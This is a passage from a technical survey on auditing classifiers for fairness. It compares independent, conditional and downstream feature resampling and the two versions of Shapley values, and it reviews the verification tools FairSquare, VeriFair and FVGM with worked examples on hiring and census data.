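| Distribution | Impossible inputs | Gap, Rule A | Influence of L, Rule A | Gap, Rule B | Influence of L, Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0% | 0.36 | – | 0.36 | – |
| Independent resampling | 15% | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Conditional resampling | 0% | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Downstream resampling | 0% | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Independent resampling tests whether the program reads L, which only Rule B does. Conditional resampling tests whether L adds anything once the other features are known. This is useful for studying prediction, but L's measured contribution to the parity gap is always zero under this test. Downstream resampling tests whether differences in lifting ability produce the gap in this population, and they produce all of it under either rule.

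An auditor can use independent resampling to check the company's claim that its program ignores lifting ability. The company needs downstream resampling to find out whether training more women to lift the load would close the gap. Neither result settles whether the gap is fair. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) discusses a college that admits fewer women because women apply more often to certain departments. One could consider this fair because the women chose those departments, or unfair if society had discouraged them from choosing others. The paper argues that the data alone may not settle the question.

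Researchers who explain individual predictions with Shapley values have a related dispute, but they use "conditional" differently. To measure a feature's contribution, they fix its value and average the prediction over the features not yet fixed. In the conditional version, they average over people who share the fixed value.

This example leaves sex aside and considers an applicant who holds a certificate (C). Under Rule A, the chance that a random applicant is hired is 0.3. It rises to 0.6 once L is known and to 1 once C is known. L adds 0.3 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its conditional Shapley value is the average, 0.15. C gets the remaining 0.55. With independent draws, L gets 0 and C gets 0.7. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues that the conditional version is a mistake because it gives credit to features that the program never reads.

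Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and replaced the top-ranked features with average values. Predicted risk fell far more when they used the ranking from independent draws, so that ranking would be more useful to a loan applicant. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) recommends reporting results from both methods when features are strongly correlated. An auditor of a parity gap could similarly report both independent and downstream resampling, since conditional resampling adds nothing.

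### The downstream resampling algorithm

For any Bayesian network and any feature i other than the protected attribute, the auditor can carry out downstream resampling as follows:

1. List the features so that each one comes after its parents, and mark the descendants of feature i.
2. Draw a person from the network and note which group they belong to.
3. Replace feature i with a draw from its overall distribution.
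4. Go through the descendants in the order of the list and redraw each from its table, using the row for its parents' current values. Leave all other features unchanged.
5. Submit the original and the altered record to the classifier, and count both decisions towards the person's original group.
6. Repeat this for a few thousand people. Calculate the fairness measure from the original decisions and again from the altered ones, and subtract the second result from the first.

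The altered records come from the distribution

P′(x) = P(xᵢ) × product over j ≠ i of P(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ).

This is the original network with one table replaced. *Introduction to Judea Pearl's Do-Calculus* (2013) calls the operation "uprooting" a node, because it removes the arrows into feature i and keeps the arrows out of it.

The auditor can use a different replacement distribution in step 3. Jackson and VanderWeele drew the disadvantaged group's values from the advantaged group's distribution. In the hiring example, this would raise the women's hiring rate to 0.48 and leave the men's unchanged, so the influence would still be 0.36. The choice of distribution matters if the feature has a different effect in each group. Suppose only 40% of the women who can lift the load hold a certificate, which adds an arrow from sex to C and widens the original gap to 0.4. Drawing everyone's L from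 the overall distribution leaves a gap of 0.1, so the influence is 0.3. Drawing women's L from the men's distribution leaves a gap of 0.16, so the influence is 0.24.

Influences from downstream resampling do not add up to the gap. Under Rule A, resampling C also removes the whole gap, so L and C each have an influence of 0.36. Both lie on the same path from sex to the decision, and breaking the path at either point removes the gap.

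Downstream resampling does not always prevent impossible inputs either. It keeps a feature consistent with its descendants but not with its parents. C has no descendants, so resampling it downstream is the same as resampling it independently. Every applicant, including those who cannot lift the load, gets a certificate with probability 0.3, and 15% of the inputs are again impossible. In Adult, if the network has an arrow from sex to relationship, redrawing relationship will still produce female husbands. If relationship has child nodes, the auditor will also need the probabilities of their values given a female husband. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) point out in *Quantifying causal influences* that data cannot supply probabilities conditional on parent values that never occur together.

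## Experiments and arguments on unrealistic audit inputs

Training does not constrain how a classifier treats impossible inputs such as the never-married husband, so its decisions on them depend on how its learning algorithm extrapolates from the patterns in real records. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. An analyst who shuffles pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

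### A simulation with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues studied permutation importance, a common way to rank a model's features. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, which is a form of independent resampling, and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. They generated the data themselves so that they would know the correct ranking. Each record has ten features between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

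y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0 × x6 + 0.5 × x7 + 0.8 × x8 + 1.2 × x9 + 1.5 × x10 + a little noise.

The coefficients give the correct ranking: x10 matters most, x6 doesn't matter, and the first five features tie. The features are independent except for x1 and x2, whose correlation is either 0 or 0.9.

They trained three kinds of model on 2,000 records: a linear regression, a random forest (the average of many decision trees) and a neural network with 20 hidden units. They repeated the simulation and averaged the rankings. All three gave the correct ranking when the correlation was 0, but only the linear regression did when it was 0.9. The forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one.

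Since 0.9 is a very high correlation, they also tested seven levels from 0 to 0.9 on samples of 100 to 5,000 records, with the coefficients of x1 and x2 lowered to 0.8. In small samples, even a weak correlation made these two features look more important than x3, x4 and x5. Larger samples removed the effect of a weak correlation but only reduced that of a strong one. With rank 1 as the least important feature, the average rank of x1 and x2 never fell below 5. It should be 4, because x1, x2 and x8 share third to fifth place.

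The same may happen with real data. Hooker and colleagues trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it and kept the same forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data.

### Why flexible models overstate correlated features

A smaller simulation in the same paper shows the mechanism. The outcome is x1 plus noise, so x2 has no effect, but the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Plotted on a square with x1 on one axis and x2 on the other, the 200 training records lie close to the diagonal. Shuffling x2 spreads the records over the whole square, including two corners where the forest had almost no training data.

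Suppose a record has x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.1, and the shuffle changes x2 to 0.9. The true outcome is still about 0.1. But x2 predicts the outcome almost as well as x1 in the training data, so some trees in the forest split the records by x2. Those trees group the altered record with training records whose outcomes are around 0.9. Other trees split by x1 and still predict about 0.1. The forest averages all the trees, so its prediction rises and x2 appears to matter. The two kinds of tree agree on real records, so the forest's accuracy on those records doesn't reveal the problem.

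This explains why an irrelevant feature gains importance, but not why x1 and x2 both gain importance in the ten-feature simulation, where both affect the outcome. Hooker and colleagues add that two correlated features rise and fall together, so they have a large joint effect on the outcome, which leads the trees to split on one or the other more often.

Neural networks make less regular errors. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data of this kind, and the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the diagonal than near it. The linear regression avoids the problem because the true relationship here is linear, so the single slope it fits for each feature is correct everywhere.

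A classifier's behaviour on unrealistic records therefore need not vouch for its treatment of real people.

### A second test, and house prices

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation with a different standard of correctness. For a linear model and squared error, the two ways of redrawing a feature give

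independent importance = 2 × coefficient² × variance of the feature,

conditional importance = 2 × coefficient² × variance that remains once the other features are known.

The variance of x1 is 1/12, so its independent importance is 0.167 whatever the correlation. Its conditional importance is also 0.167 when the features are independent, but falls to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9, because x2 already contains most of the information in x1. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the conditional figure as the true importance, so by their standard shuffling overstates the importance of x1 about fivefold at that correlation, even for the linear model.

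In their runs, shuffling gave x1 and x2 an importance close to 0.167 for both the linear model and the neural network. Only the forest gave them a higher importance. The neural network result conflicts with the earlier finding. The two teams used different software, and the newer networks fitted the data almost perfectly, so the result for networks may depend on how well they are trained.

Borgonovo and colleagues also trained three models on the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 districts, with prices in thousands of dollars. A linear regression that included the products of pairs of features was the most accurate on held-out data, explaining 92% of the variance in price, against 85% for a neural network and 80% for a forest, but it extrapolated the worst. Shuffling a single zoning feature increased its squared error by about 220, compared with a price variance of 84. When the shuffle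 was restricted to plausible values, the increase was 0.72. One calculation on altered records included a predicted price of about minus $1 million for a home worth $8,800.

The forest's importance scores changed much less. In the simulation, the forest was the worst of the three models and the linear model was safe, but on the housing data the order was nearly reversed. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's type or accuracy to tell whether it extrapolates sensibly.

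### How far this applies to an audit

Hooker and colleagues wanted to learn about the process that generated the data. They distinguish this from a "model audit", which takes the model as given and describes its behaviour. For an auditor, the odd predictions are real behaviour rather than measurement errors, since the lender's classifier would make those decisions if it received those records. An influence from independent resampling correctly describes the program, but it is misleading when the auditor reads it as a description of how the program treats applicants.

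To avoid extrapolation, they recommend redrawing the feature conditionally on the others, training a new model without the feature's information, or ideally both. An outside auditor can't retrain a lender's classifier, so they can only do the conditional redraw. But as the hiring example showed, redrawing a feature given all the others leaves the parity gap unchanged, so an auditor can't use it to find which feature produces the gap.

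*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* also warns that shuffling can make unimportant features look important when features are correlated, and proposes a conditional method. Researchers who explain individual decisions do not agree that conditional draws solve this problem.

### Two versions of the Shapley value

For an individual decision, the Shapley value divides the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction among the person's features, again by averaging over every possible order. If v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known, then

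contribution of feature j = average over all orders of [v(S and j) − v(S)],

where S contains the features that come before j.

The dispute is about how to calculate v(S). The conditional version averages over people who share the known values, as in the hiring example, while the independent version takes the other features from people chosen at random and can create impossible inputs. The designers of SHAP, the best-known software for these calculations, originally defined v(S) conditionally but approximated it with independent draws because conditional distributions are hard to estimate.

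Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) aimed to improve the approximation in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They think v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. If that person learns that an applicant has a high income, they should also revise their guess about the applicant's savings, but independent draws prevent this.

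They estimated the conditional distributions in several ways, for example by giving more weight to training records that resemble the person in question. In a simulation with ten skewed, correlated features, the version that assumes independence differed from the true Shapley values by 1.18 on average, compared with 0.20 for their best method. They defined the true values conditionally, so the simulation shows that their estimates are good but doesn't test whether the conditional definition is right.

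Their mortgage example shows how much the choice between the conditional and independent versions can matter to one person. They trained a model to predict default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. The two versions agreed closely on features that were nearly independent of the rest, but differed greatly on strongly correlated ones. For one customer, the conditional version showed one group of features raising the predicted risk the most, while the independent version showed the same group lowering it the most. If the customer asked which parts of their banking history counted against them, the bank could give opposite answers depending on which version its software used.

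### A copied feature

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that this line of work is misdirected because the independent draws it replaces were already correct. Their main example has two features that are always equal and a model that uses only the first.

Suppose that half the moving company's applicants are men, and that every man can lift the load and no woman can. The program receives both lifting ability (L) and sex, but it uses only L and hires everyone who can lift. For a man who is hired, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

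| What the auditor knows | Expected decision, conditional | Expected decision, independent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| He can lift the load | 1 | 1 |
| He is a man | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so L and sex get 0.25 each. In the independent version, learning that he is a man changes nothing, because the auditor draws his lifting ability from all applicants, so L gets 0.5 and sex gets 0. The same calculation for a woman gives −0.25 each in the conditional version, and −0.5 for L and 0 for sex in the independent one.

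A report based on the conditional version would therefore indicate that this program uses sex, although the program never reads that feature. Even with the imperfect correlation in the original numbers, where 80% of men and 20% of women can lift, the conditional version attributes to sex 0.15 of the 0.5 difference between a hired man's outcome and the average.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* explains why this doesn't break one of the rules that define the Shapley value, which gives zero to any feature that contributes nothing. The rule concerns whether a feature changes v, regardless of whether the program itself reads it. In the conditional version, sex changes v because it reveals lifting ability.

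The independent version assigns sex zero influence on the decisions of a company that hires every man and no woman. It gets this zero by averaging over men who cannot lift, and this population has none. The result is correct about the program, but an applicant might reasonably want to know more than how the program works.

### Which version suits a fairness audit

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the independent version shows how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to take another value, while the conditional version shows how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value. Chen and colleagues take a similar position, calling the independent version true to the model and the conditional version true to the data. Their experiments on loan applicants and simulated genes favoured different versions.

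The conditional Shapley value is an awkward measure of whether a program uses sex. If sex comes first in the order, its contribution for each person is the approval rate for that person's sex minus the overall rate, so the difference between a man's contribution and a woman's is the parity gap. If sex comes last, its contribution is zero for any program that doesn't read it. The Shapley value averages the contributions over all orders, so it mixes the parity gap with the program's direct use of sex. An auditor is better off measuring the two separately.

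Independent draws are better for checking whether a program reads sex, but passing that check alone says little about whether the program is fair. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) points out that black-box methods of this kind only describe features that the program receives. Hansen and Loftus simulated a hiring process in which experience grows with age at different rates for men and women, and trained one model on experience alone. A plot of that model's predictions can show how they vary with experience, but not that gender affects experience.

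Removing a protected attribute from the training data can cause a model to use a proxy for it. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine loan clerks who set interest rates according to salary and race. The clerks ignore applicants' postcodes, which have a correlation of r with race. A linear model trained on these decisions gives postcode no weight if race is included, but a weight proportional to r if race is left out.

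If salary is unrelated to race and postcode, and the features are on the same scale, postcode has a weight of r, the correlation between race and postcode. The groups' average postcodes differ by r times the difference in the race variable, so the racial gap in interest rates is r² times its original size. With a correlation of 0.5, a quarter of the gap remains in a model that never receives race.

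An independent-draw audit would give race a value of zero. It would give postcode a nonzero value for most applicants, and redrawing postcode independently would remove the remaining gap. The method can therefore find the proxy if the auditor looks at every feature, not just race. The auditor still needs a model of the population to explain why postcode affects the groups differently.

Conditional values are more useful for finding which facts about real applicants correlate with approval, whether or not the program reads them. To compute these values, the auditor must estimate conditional distributions for mostly categorical features, such as marital status and occupation. Aas and colleagues built their methods for numerical features and acknowledge that some of these methods are harder to apply to categorical ones. A Bayesian network is a natural alternative because its tables work with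 categories directly.

### Recent comparisons on census data

Experiments that compare the two versions on fairness tasks appear rare, even in 2025 and 2026. The choice matters for at least one recent audit method. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes an Equal Treatment Inspector, a second classifier trained to predict each person's protected attribute from the Shapley values of the decision about them. If the inspector does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the audited model treats the groups differently, even if their approval rates are equal.

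This conclusion can be wrong with conditional values. Suppose half the men and half the women pass a skills test, and a company hires everyone who passes. Its program also receives a referee's rating but ignores it. The referee is biased, giving one point for passing the test and one for being a man. The Shapley values of the test and the rating are as follows.

| Applicant | Rating | Conditional: test, rating | Independent: test, rating |
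|---|---|---|---|
| Man, passed | 2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| Woman, passed | 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Man, failed | 1 | −0.5, 0 | −0.5, 0 |
| Woman, failed | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.5, 0 |

Each of the four kinds of applicant has a different pair of conditional values, so the inspector could identify every applicant's sex. It would then report unequal treatment, even though the program uses only a test on which men and women do equally well and hires them at the same rate. With independent values, the inspector could identify sex no better than chance and would correctly report no unequal treatment.

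The difference may be smaller in real data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the two versions on four prediction tasks from US census data, using a similar detector that detects changes in a population through changes in the Shapley values. The two versions could give different values for individual people, but the differences largely vanished when the detector compared whole distributions. This is somewhat reassuring for an auditor who compares groups, although the experiment tested for changes in the population, not for unequal treatment of men and women.

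## FairSquare: the same classifiers under independent and correlated features

An auditor who builds a population model must decide whether to include correlations between features. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, show how much this choice can matter. They checked 13 classifiers trained on Adult against three population models, one with independent features and two with correlated features. The classifiers stayed the same, so any change in a verdict came from the population model.

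### A population written as a program

FairSquare is a tool that proves whether a classifier passes a fairness test. It takes two short programs as input, the classifier and a population model that draws one random person each time it runs. In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) replace the usual dataset with a model because a dataset may not represent the people the classifier will judge. They imagine a government agency publishing a census-based population model that employers would have to use to test their software.

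Their main example is a hiring program. The population model draws three numbers for each applicant from bell curves:

- Ethnicity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Applicants with a value above 10, about 16% of the total, belong to a protected minority.
- College rank has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, and lower is better. The model adds 5 for members of the minority.
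- Experience has a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 5.

The program does not read ethnicity and hires anyone from a top-five college. It also hires anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5, so an applicant from the 20th-ranked college needs more than 15 years of experience.

Any Bayesian network can take this form, with if-statements in place of the rows of a conditional probability table. The network in this example has one arrow, from ethnicity to college rank.

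The formulas for normal distributions give hiring rates of about 19% for the majority and 9% for the minority. The disparate impact ratio is 0.48, well below the 0.9 that the example requires. Albarghouthi and colleagues then multiply experience by five in the hiring rule, so that college rank matters less. The hiring rates rise to about 87% and 82%, and the ratio rises to 0.95, which meets the requirement. Part of this improvement comes from hiring nearly everyone, since the ratio approaches 1 as both rates approach 100%.

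### Measuring a probability with boxes

FairSquare needs a method that also works when no simple formula exists. Each applicant in the example consists of three random numbers, which makes them a point in three-dimensional space. The majority applicants whom the program hires fill a region of this space. The probability of drawing such an applicant is the volume of the region, weighted by how likely each point is:

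P(hired and in the majority) = integral over the region of p(ethnicity) × p(college rank) × p(experience).

The region has a slanted side, where experience minus college rank equals −5, which makes the integral difficult. The integral over a box with sides parallel to the axes is easy, because the three draws are independent and their probabilities multiply. FairSquare therefore fills the region with boxes that do not overlap.

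Suppose the first box holds all majority applicants from top-five colleges. Its probability is 0.841 × 0.023 = 0.019. A second box holds majority applicants from colleges ranked 5 to 15 who have more than 10 years of experience, with probability 0.841 × 0.136 × 0.5 = 0.057. The program hires everyone in either box, so the probability that an applicant is in the majority and is hired is at least 0.076.

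Boxes outside the region give an upper bound. One holds all minority applicants, with probability 0.159. Another holds majority applicants from colleges ranked 20 or worse who have at most 15 years of experience, none of whom the program hires. Its probability is 0.841 × 0.691 × 0.841 = 0.489. The two boxes total 0.648, so the probability that an applicant is in the majority and hired is at most 0.352. The true value is 0.156, and adding more boxes brings both bounds closer to it.

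FairSquare finds the boxes with an SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of logical conditions. It looks first for large boxes in likely areas, using a step-shaped approximation of each bell curve as a guide. The approximation affects only the speed, because FairSquare calculates each box's probability from the real curve.

FairSquare uses the bounds on the hiring rates to bound their ratio, and stops when both bounds on the ratio lie on the same side of the threshold. The result is a proof, and an outsider can check it using the boxes as a certificate. Like Ghosh and colleagues' program, however, FairSquare needs the classifier's formula.

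### Thirteen classifiers and three populations

The 13 classifiers predict whether a person in Adult has a high income. Albarghouthi and colleagues imagine an employer using these predictions to set salaries. A classifier passes if it assigns high salaries to women at more than 0.85 times the rate for men.

The decision trees contain between 4 and 44 conditions. The linear support vector machines (SVMs) compare a weighted sum of three to six features with a threshold, and the neural networks have only one or two hidden units. Two of the 13 are copies of other classifiers, modified to include a crude form of affirmative action for women.

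The first population model draws every feature independently. The second is a Bayesian network, and the third is the same network with a constraint on age and education. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, includes the network's code. Sex is the parent of capital gain, and both are parents of age, education and capital loss. Because the features are numerical, the network uses normal distributions instead of the rows of probabilities that a categorical network would have.

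| Classifier | Accuracy | Independent | Network | Network with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 4 conditions | 0.79 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Tree, 14 conditions | 0.71 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tree, 16 conditions | 0.79 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Same tree, affirmative action | 0.76 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tree, 44 conditions | 0.82 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| SVM, 3 features | 0.79 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
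| SVM, 4 features | 0.79 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Same SVM, affirmative action | 0.78 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| SVM, 5 features | 0.79 | Pass | Fail | No verdict |
| SVM, 6 features | 0.79 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Neural network, 2 inputs, 1 hidden unit | 0.65 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Neural network, 2 inputs, 2 hidden units | 0.67 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Neural network, 3 inputs, 2 hidden units | 0.74 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

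FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems, with 21 passes and 11 failures. All 11 classifiers that it could decide under independence passed. It also decided all 11 under the first network, where six failed. The six include three of the four original trees, none of which uses sex as an input.

The published paper gives conflicting results for the largest tree under the first network. The text describes the tree as undecided, with a ratio between 0.70 and 0.88, but the table lists a failure after 178.9 seconds. The table is very probably right, because a later team reran the problem with two different tools and both found a failure.

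Every classifier that failed has an accuracy of at least 0.79, and every one that passed under the network is less accurate. This may be a coincidence, since there are so few classifiers, but it could also be because the features that predict income best differ most between men and women.

### Why independence guarantees a pass

The population affects a group's approval rate only through P(x | g), the share of the group with each combination x of the features that the classifier reads. If the classifier does not read sex and the population model makes sex independent of everything else, then P(x | women) = P(x | men) = P(x). Both groups then have the same approval rate whatever the classifier does, so the ratio is 1. In the college example, the same hiring program would pass if the population model did not add 5 to the minority's college rank.

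*Quantifying Program Bias* wrongly states that all programs are fair when features are independent. A program that approves every man and no woman is unfair in any population. The published version limits the claim to programs that do not read sex. For these programs, passing under independence gives no information about how they would treat real men and women.

The effect is easy to follow in the four-feature SVM. *Quantifying Program Bias* prints the version with affirmative action, and removing the line that the code labels as such presumably gives the original. This classifier reads sex but gives it almost no weight. It approves nearly everyone with a capital gain above $3,840 and almost nobody else, and being a man lowers that threshold by about $1. The affirmative action lowers it to about $1,920 for women. The printed bell curves then give these approval rates:

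| Classifier | Population | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Independent | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Original | Network | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| With affirmative action | Independent | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.28 |
| With affirmative action | Network | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.03 |

The original classifier fails under the Bayesian network because men's capital gains are higher on average and more variable. The independent model gives both sexes the same distribution of gains, which removes the difference the classifier responds to.

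FairSquare's test is one-sided, so a ratio of 1.28 passes. Albarghouthi and colleagues mention a stricter test that also requires the men's rate to be more than 0.85 times the women's. Under that test, the original classifier would pass only with independent features, and the corrected version would pass only with the network. The corrected version would fail with independent features because 0.35 / 0.45 is 0.78. An employer who relied on the independent model would therefore reject the correction as unfair to men.

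### What a constraint adds

The third population model adds one rule to the network. If a person's education number is higher than their age, the program raises the age to match. In the Adult dataset, the education number increases with the level of education, roughly like years of schooling.

The network needs this rule because it has no arrow between age and education. It draws them independently once it has drawn sex and capital gain, and about 2% of the people it produces have more years of education than years of age. Adding an arrow would make such people rarer, but a bell curve never rules out any value completely. A table of categories can contain zeros, but someone has to enter one for every forbidden combination, whereas a constraint excludes them all in one line. *Fairness as a Program Property* gives the example of a rule that no input is both a woman and a priest, and an auditor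 could exclude never-married husbands from a population model in the same way.

The constraint doesn't remove every impossible input. If the network draws a four-year-old with an education number of 10, the constraint raises the age to 10, which is still below Adult's minimum of 17. About 6% of the model's people are under 17. A larger problem is that about 44% have a negative capital gain, which is impossible in Adult because losses are recorded in a separate column. The ratio of 0.66 for the SVM therefore describes the fitted bell curves, and the ratio among the real people in Adult could be quite different.

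Constraints also do not replace the network's correlations. If the auditor added the same rule to the independent model, age and education would become consistent with each other, but both would still be independent of sex. Every classifier that doesn't use sex as an input would therefore still pass.

In this experiment, the constraint changed none of the verdicts that FairSquare reached under both networks. This is unsurprising, since the constraint alters only about one person in fifty.

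### What the correlations cost

FairSquare took longer when the population model was more realistic. The table shows how many seconds it spent finding boxes for the smallest and largest trees.

| Classifier | Independent | Network | Network with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 4 conditions | 1.3 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Tree, 44 conditions | 63.5 | 178.9 | 484.0 |

These times exclude an earlier algebraic step that simplifies the formulas. For the largest tree, that step took another 9.8, 94.3 and 222.4 seconds, so the full calculation with the constraint took almost 12 minutes.

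The constraint adds verification time because it compares two features. A tree's conditions usually compare one feature with a fixed number, which gives the region sides parallel to the axes that boxes fit well. Comparing age with education gives the region a slanted side, which boxes can only approximate. The regions for SVMs and neural networks already have slanted sides, and these classifiers account for all seven unsolved problems. FairSquare had a limit of 900 seconds for each stage. For the six-feature SVM with independent features, it reached the limit after establishing only that the ratio was between 0.02 and 35.3.

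The smallest neural network was one exception to the pattern, taking 456.1 seconds with the plain Bayesian network but 132.9 with the constraint. Two earlier tools that also give exact guarantees did much worse on correlated features. Each solved three of the 13 problems with the plain Bayesian network and none with the constraint.

### VeriFair: sampling until the answer is clear

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) replaces the boxes with random sampling. Its tool, VeriFair, draws people from the population model, runs the classifier on them, and estimates each group's approval rate. It calculates a margin of error after each draw and stops once the ratio of these rates is clearly above or below the threshold.

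An ordinary margin of error is not valid here, because it assumes that the auditor chose the sample size in advance. An auditor who checks after every person and stops at the first convincing result gives chance many opportunities to mislead. VeriFair uses a slightly wider margin that remains valid whenever the auditor stops:

margin = square root of { [0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ)] / n }.

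n is the number of people sampled from a group, and δ is the accepted probability that the true rate lies outside the margin. Bastani and colleagues allowed a total error probability of one in ten billion, split equally between the two groups. At n = 30,000, the margin is 0.024, compared with 0.020 for a standard bound with a fixed sample size.

In a rerun of all 39 problems, VeriFair solved each one in less than 200 seconds. All 13 classifiers passed with independent features. Seven failed under the plain Bayesian network, and the same seven failed with the constraint. These were the six that FairSquare had already found, plus the six-feature SVM. VeriFair was faster than FairSquare on 30 of the problems. Ghosh and colleagues later compared both tools with their own on linear classifiers.

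Correlations add little to VeriFair's running time, because it only samples from the population model and runs the classifier. The largest tree took 33.3 seconds with independent features, 17.5 with the network and 22.1 with the constraint. The smallest took 21.2, 1.6 and 1.4 seconds. Both trees were faster to verify with the network than with independent features, presumably because the network moved the ratio further from 0.85, so a smaller sample was enough.

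VeriFair also works for much larger classifiers. Bastani and colleagues tested a neural network that recognizes drawings of dogs, using other neural networks to generate the drawings. These networks had about 16 million parameters in total. The test took roughly ten minutes and compared how often the classifier recognized dogs drawn by people in the United States and by people elsewhere.

The true ratio in that test was about 0.59. When Bastani and colleagues set the threshold at 0.60, VeriFair took 84 hours to return a result. At 0.59, it had not returned one after 96 hours. If the ratio exactly equals the threshold, sampling can never establish whether the classifier passes. FairSquare has the same weakness, since its bounds would keep closing in on the threshold from both sides.

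VeriFair can also check other fairness measures. In one test, Bastani and colleagues drew each woman's education as if she were a man and left her other features unchanged. A classifier passed if the women's approval rate was at most 0.15 below the men's. The largest tree and the six-feature SVM both passed, although they fail the ratio test. Education may not explain those failures, because the new test also replaces the ratio with a difference. For example, the four-feature SVM's rates of 0.25 and 0.38 differ by 0.13, so it would meet the 0.15 limit without any change to women's education.

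Unlike FairSquare, VeriFair can give the wrong verdict if it draws an unlucky sample. At a probability of one in ten billion, this risk hardly matters, and VeriFair gave the correct answers in all ten runs of the benchmark. It also produces no certificate, so an outsider has no boxes to check. But it needs only query access to the classifier, so an outside auditor can use it. An auditor without a population model could run it on real applicants as they arrive, although an unfair classifier would then be making real decisions until VeriFair detected the problem.

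VeriFair's error probability accounts only for sampling error. Even if the population model gives nearly half of all people a negative capital gain, VeriFair's verdict about that modeled population will almost certainly be correct.

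## FVGM: a Bayesian network inside an exact fairness calculation

FairSquare, which fills a region with boxes, and VeriFair, which draws random people, both work with almost any population model. FVGM (Fairness Verification with Graphical Models) works specifically with a Bayesian network and calculates approval rates directly from the network's tables. Ghosh and colleagues designed it for linear classifiers, which approve a person when a weighted sum of features reaches a threshold.

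### Justicia, the predecessor

*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020), an earlier paper by the same team, turns classifiers into logical formulas. Its program, also called Justicia, assigns a probability to each yes/no statement in the formula, and a solver calculates the probability that the whole formula is true. In one example, a decision tree approves health insurance for applicants with a fitness of at least 0.61 if their income is at least 0.29, and for less fit applicants if their income is at least 0.69. Among all applicants, 41% pass the fitness test, 93% pass the lower income test and 9% pass the higher one. Using these probabilities for both age groups gives each a calculated approval rate of 0.41 × 0.93 + 0.59 × 0.09 = 0.43. Using separate probabilities for each group gives 0.82 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.01 = 0.72 for applicants under 40 and 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.18 = 0.19 for the rest.

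The exact disparate impact ratio of this tree is 0.26. Justicia returned 0.25, while FairSquare and VeriFair both returned 0.99. The 0.99 presumably comes from a population model in which age was independent of fitness and income, since the tree does not use age and both tools also accept correlated populations.

Justicia can handle several protected attributes at once. On the Adult dataset, the ratio of the least favoured group's rate to the most favoured group's fell from about 0.9 with five racial groups to about 0.3 with 40 groups defined by race, sex and age. Some fall is expected, because splitting groups can widen the gap between the highest and lowest rates but cannot narrow it.

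Justicia can search for the most and least favoured groups instead of calculating a rate for every group, but the search uses the overall probabilities. When Ghosh and colleagues added sex to the insurance example, the search returned women under 40 as the least favoured group. The age in this result is arbitrary because the formula does not contain age. With separate probabilities for each age group, the approval rate is 0.72 for women under 40 and 0.19 for older women.

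Even when Justicia calculates each group's rate separately, it treats the features as independent within the group. Ghosh and colleagues also note that translating a linear classifier into a logical formula, as Justicia requires, usually produces a large formula, which the user can shrink by dropping features with small weights. FVGM doesn't need this translation, and its network can include correlations between features within a group.

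### A weighted sum of random features

FVGM first assumes that every feature is 0 or 1 and that every weight is a whole number. The classifier approves a person if

w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + ... + wn × xn ≥ t,

where the w's are the weights, the x's are the features and t is the threshold. A group's approval rate is then the probability that a weighted sum of random yes/no features reaches t.

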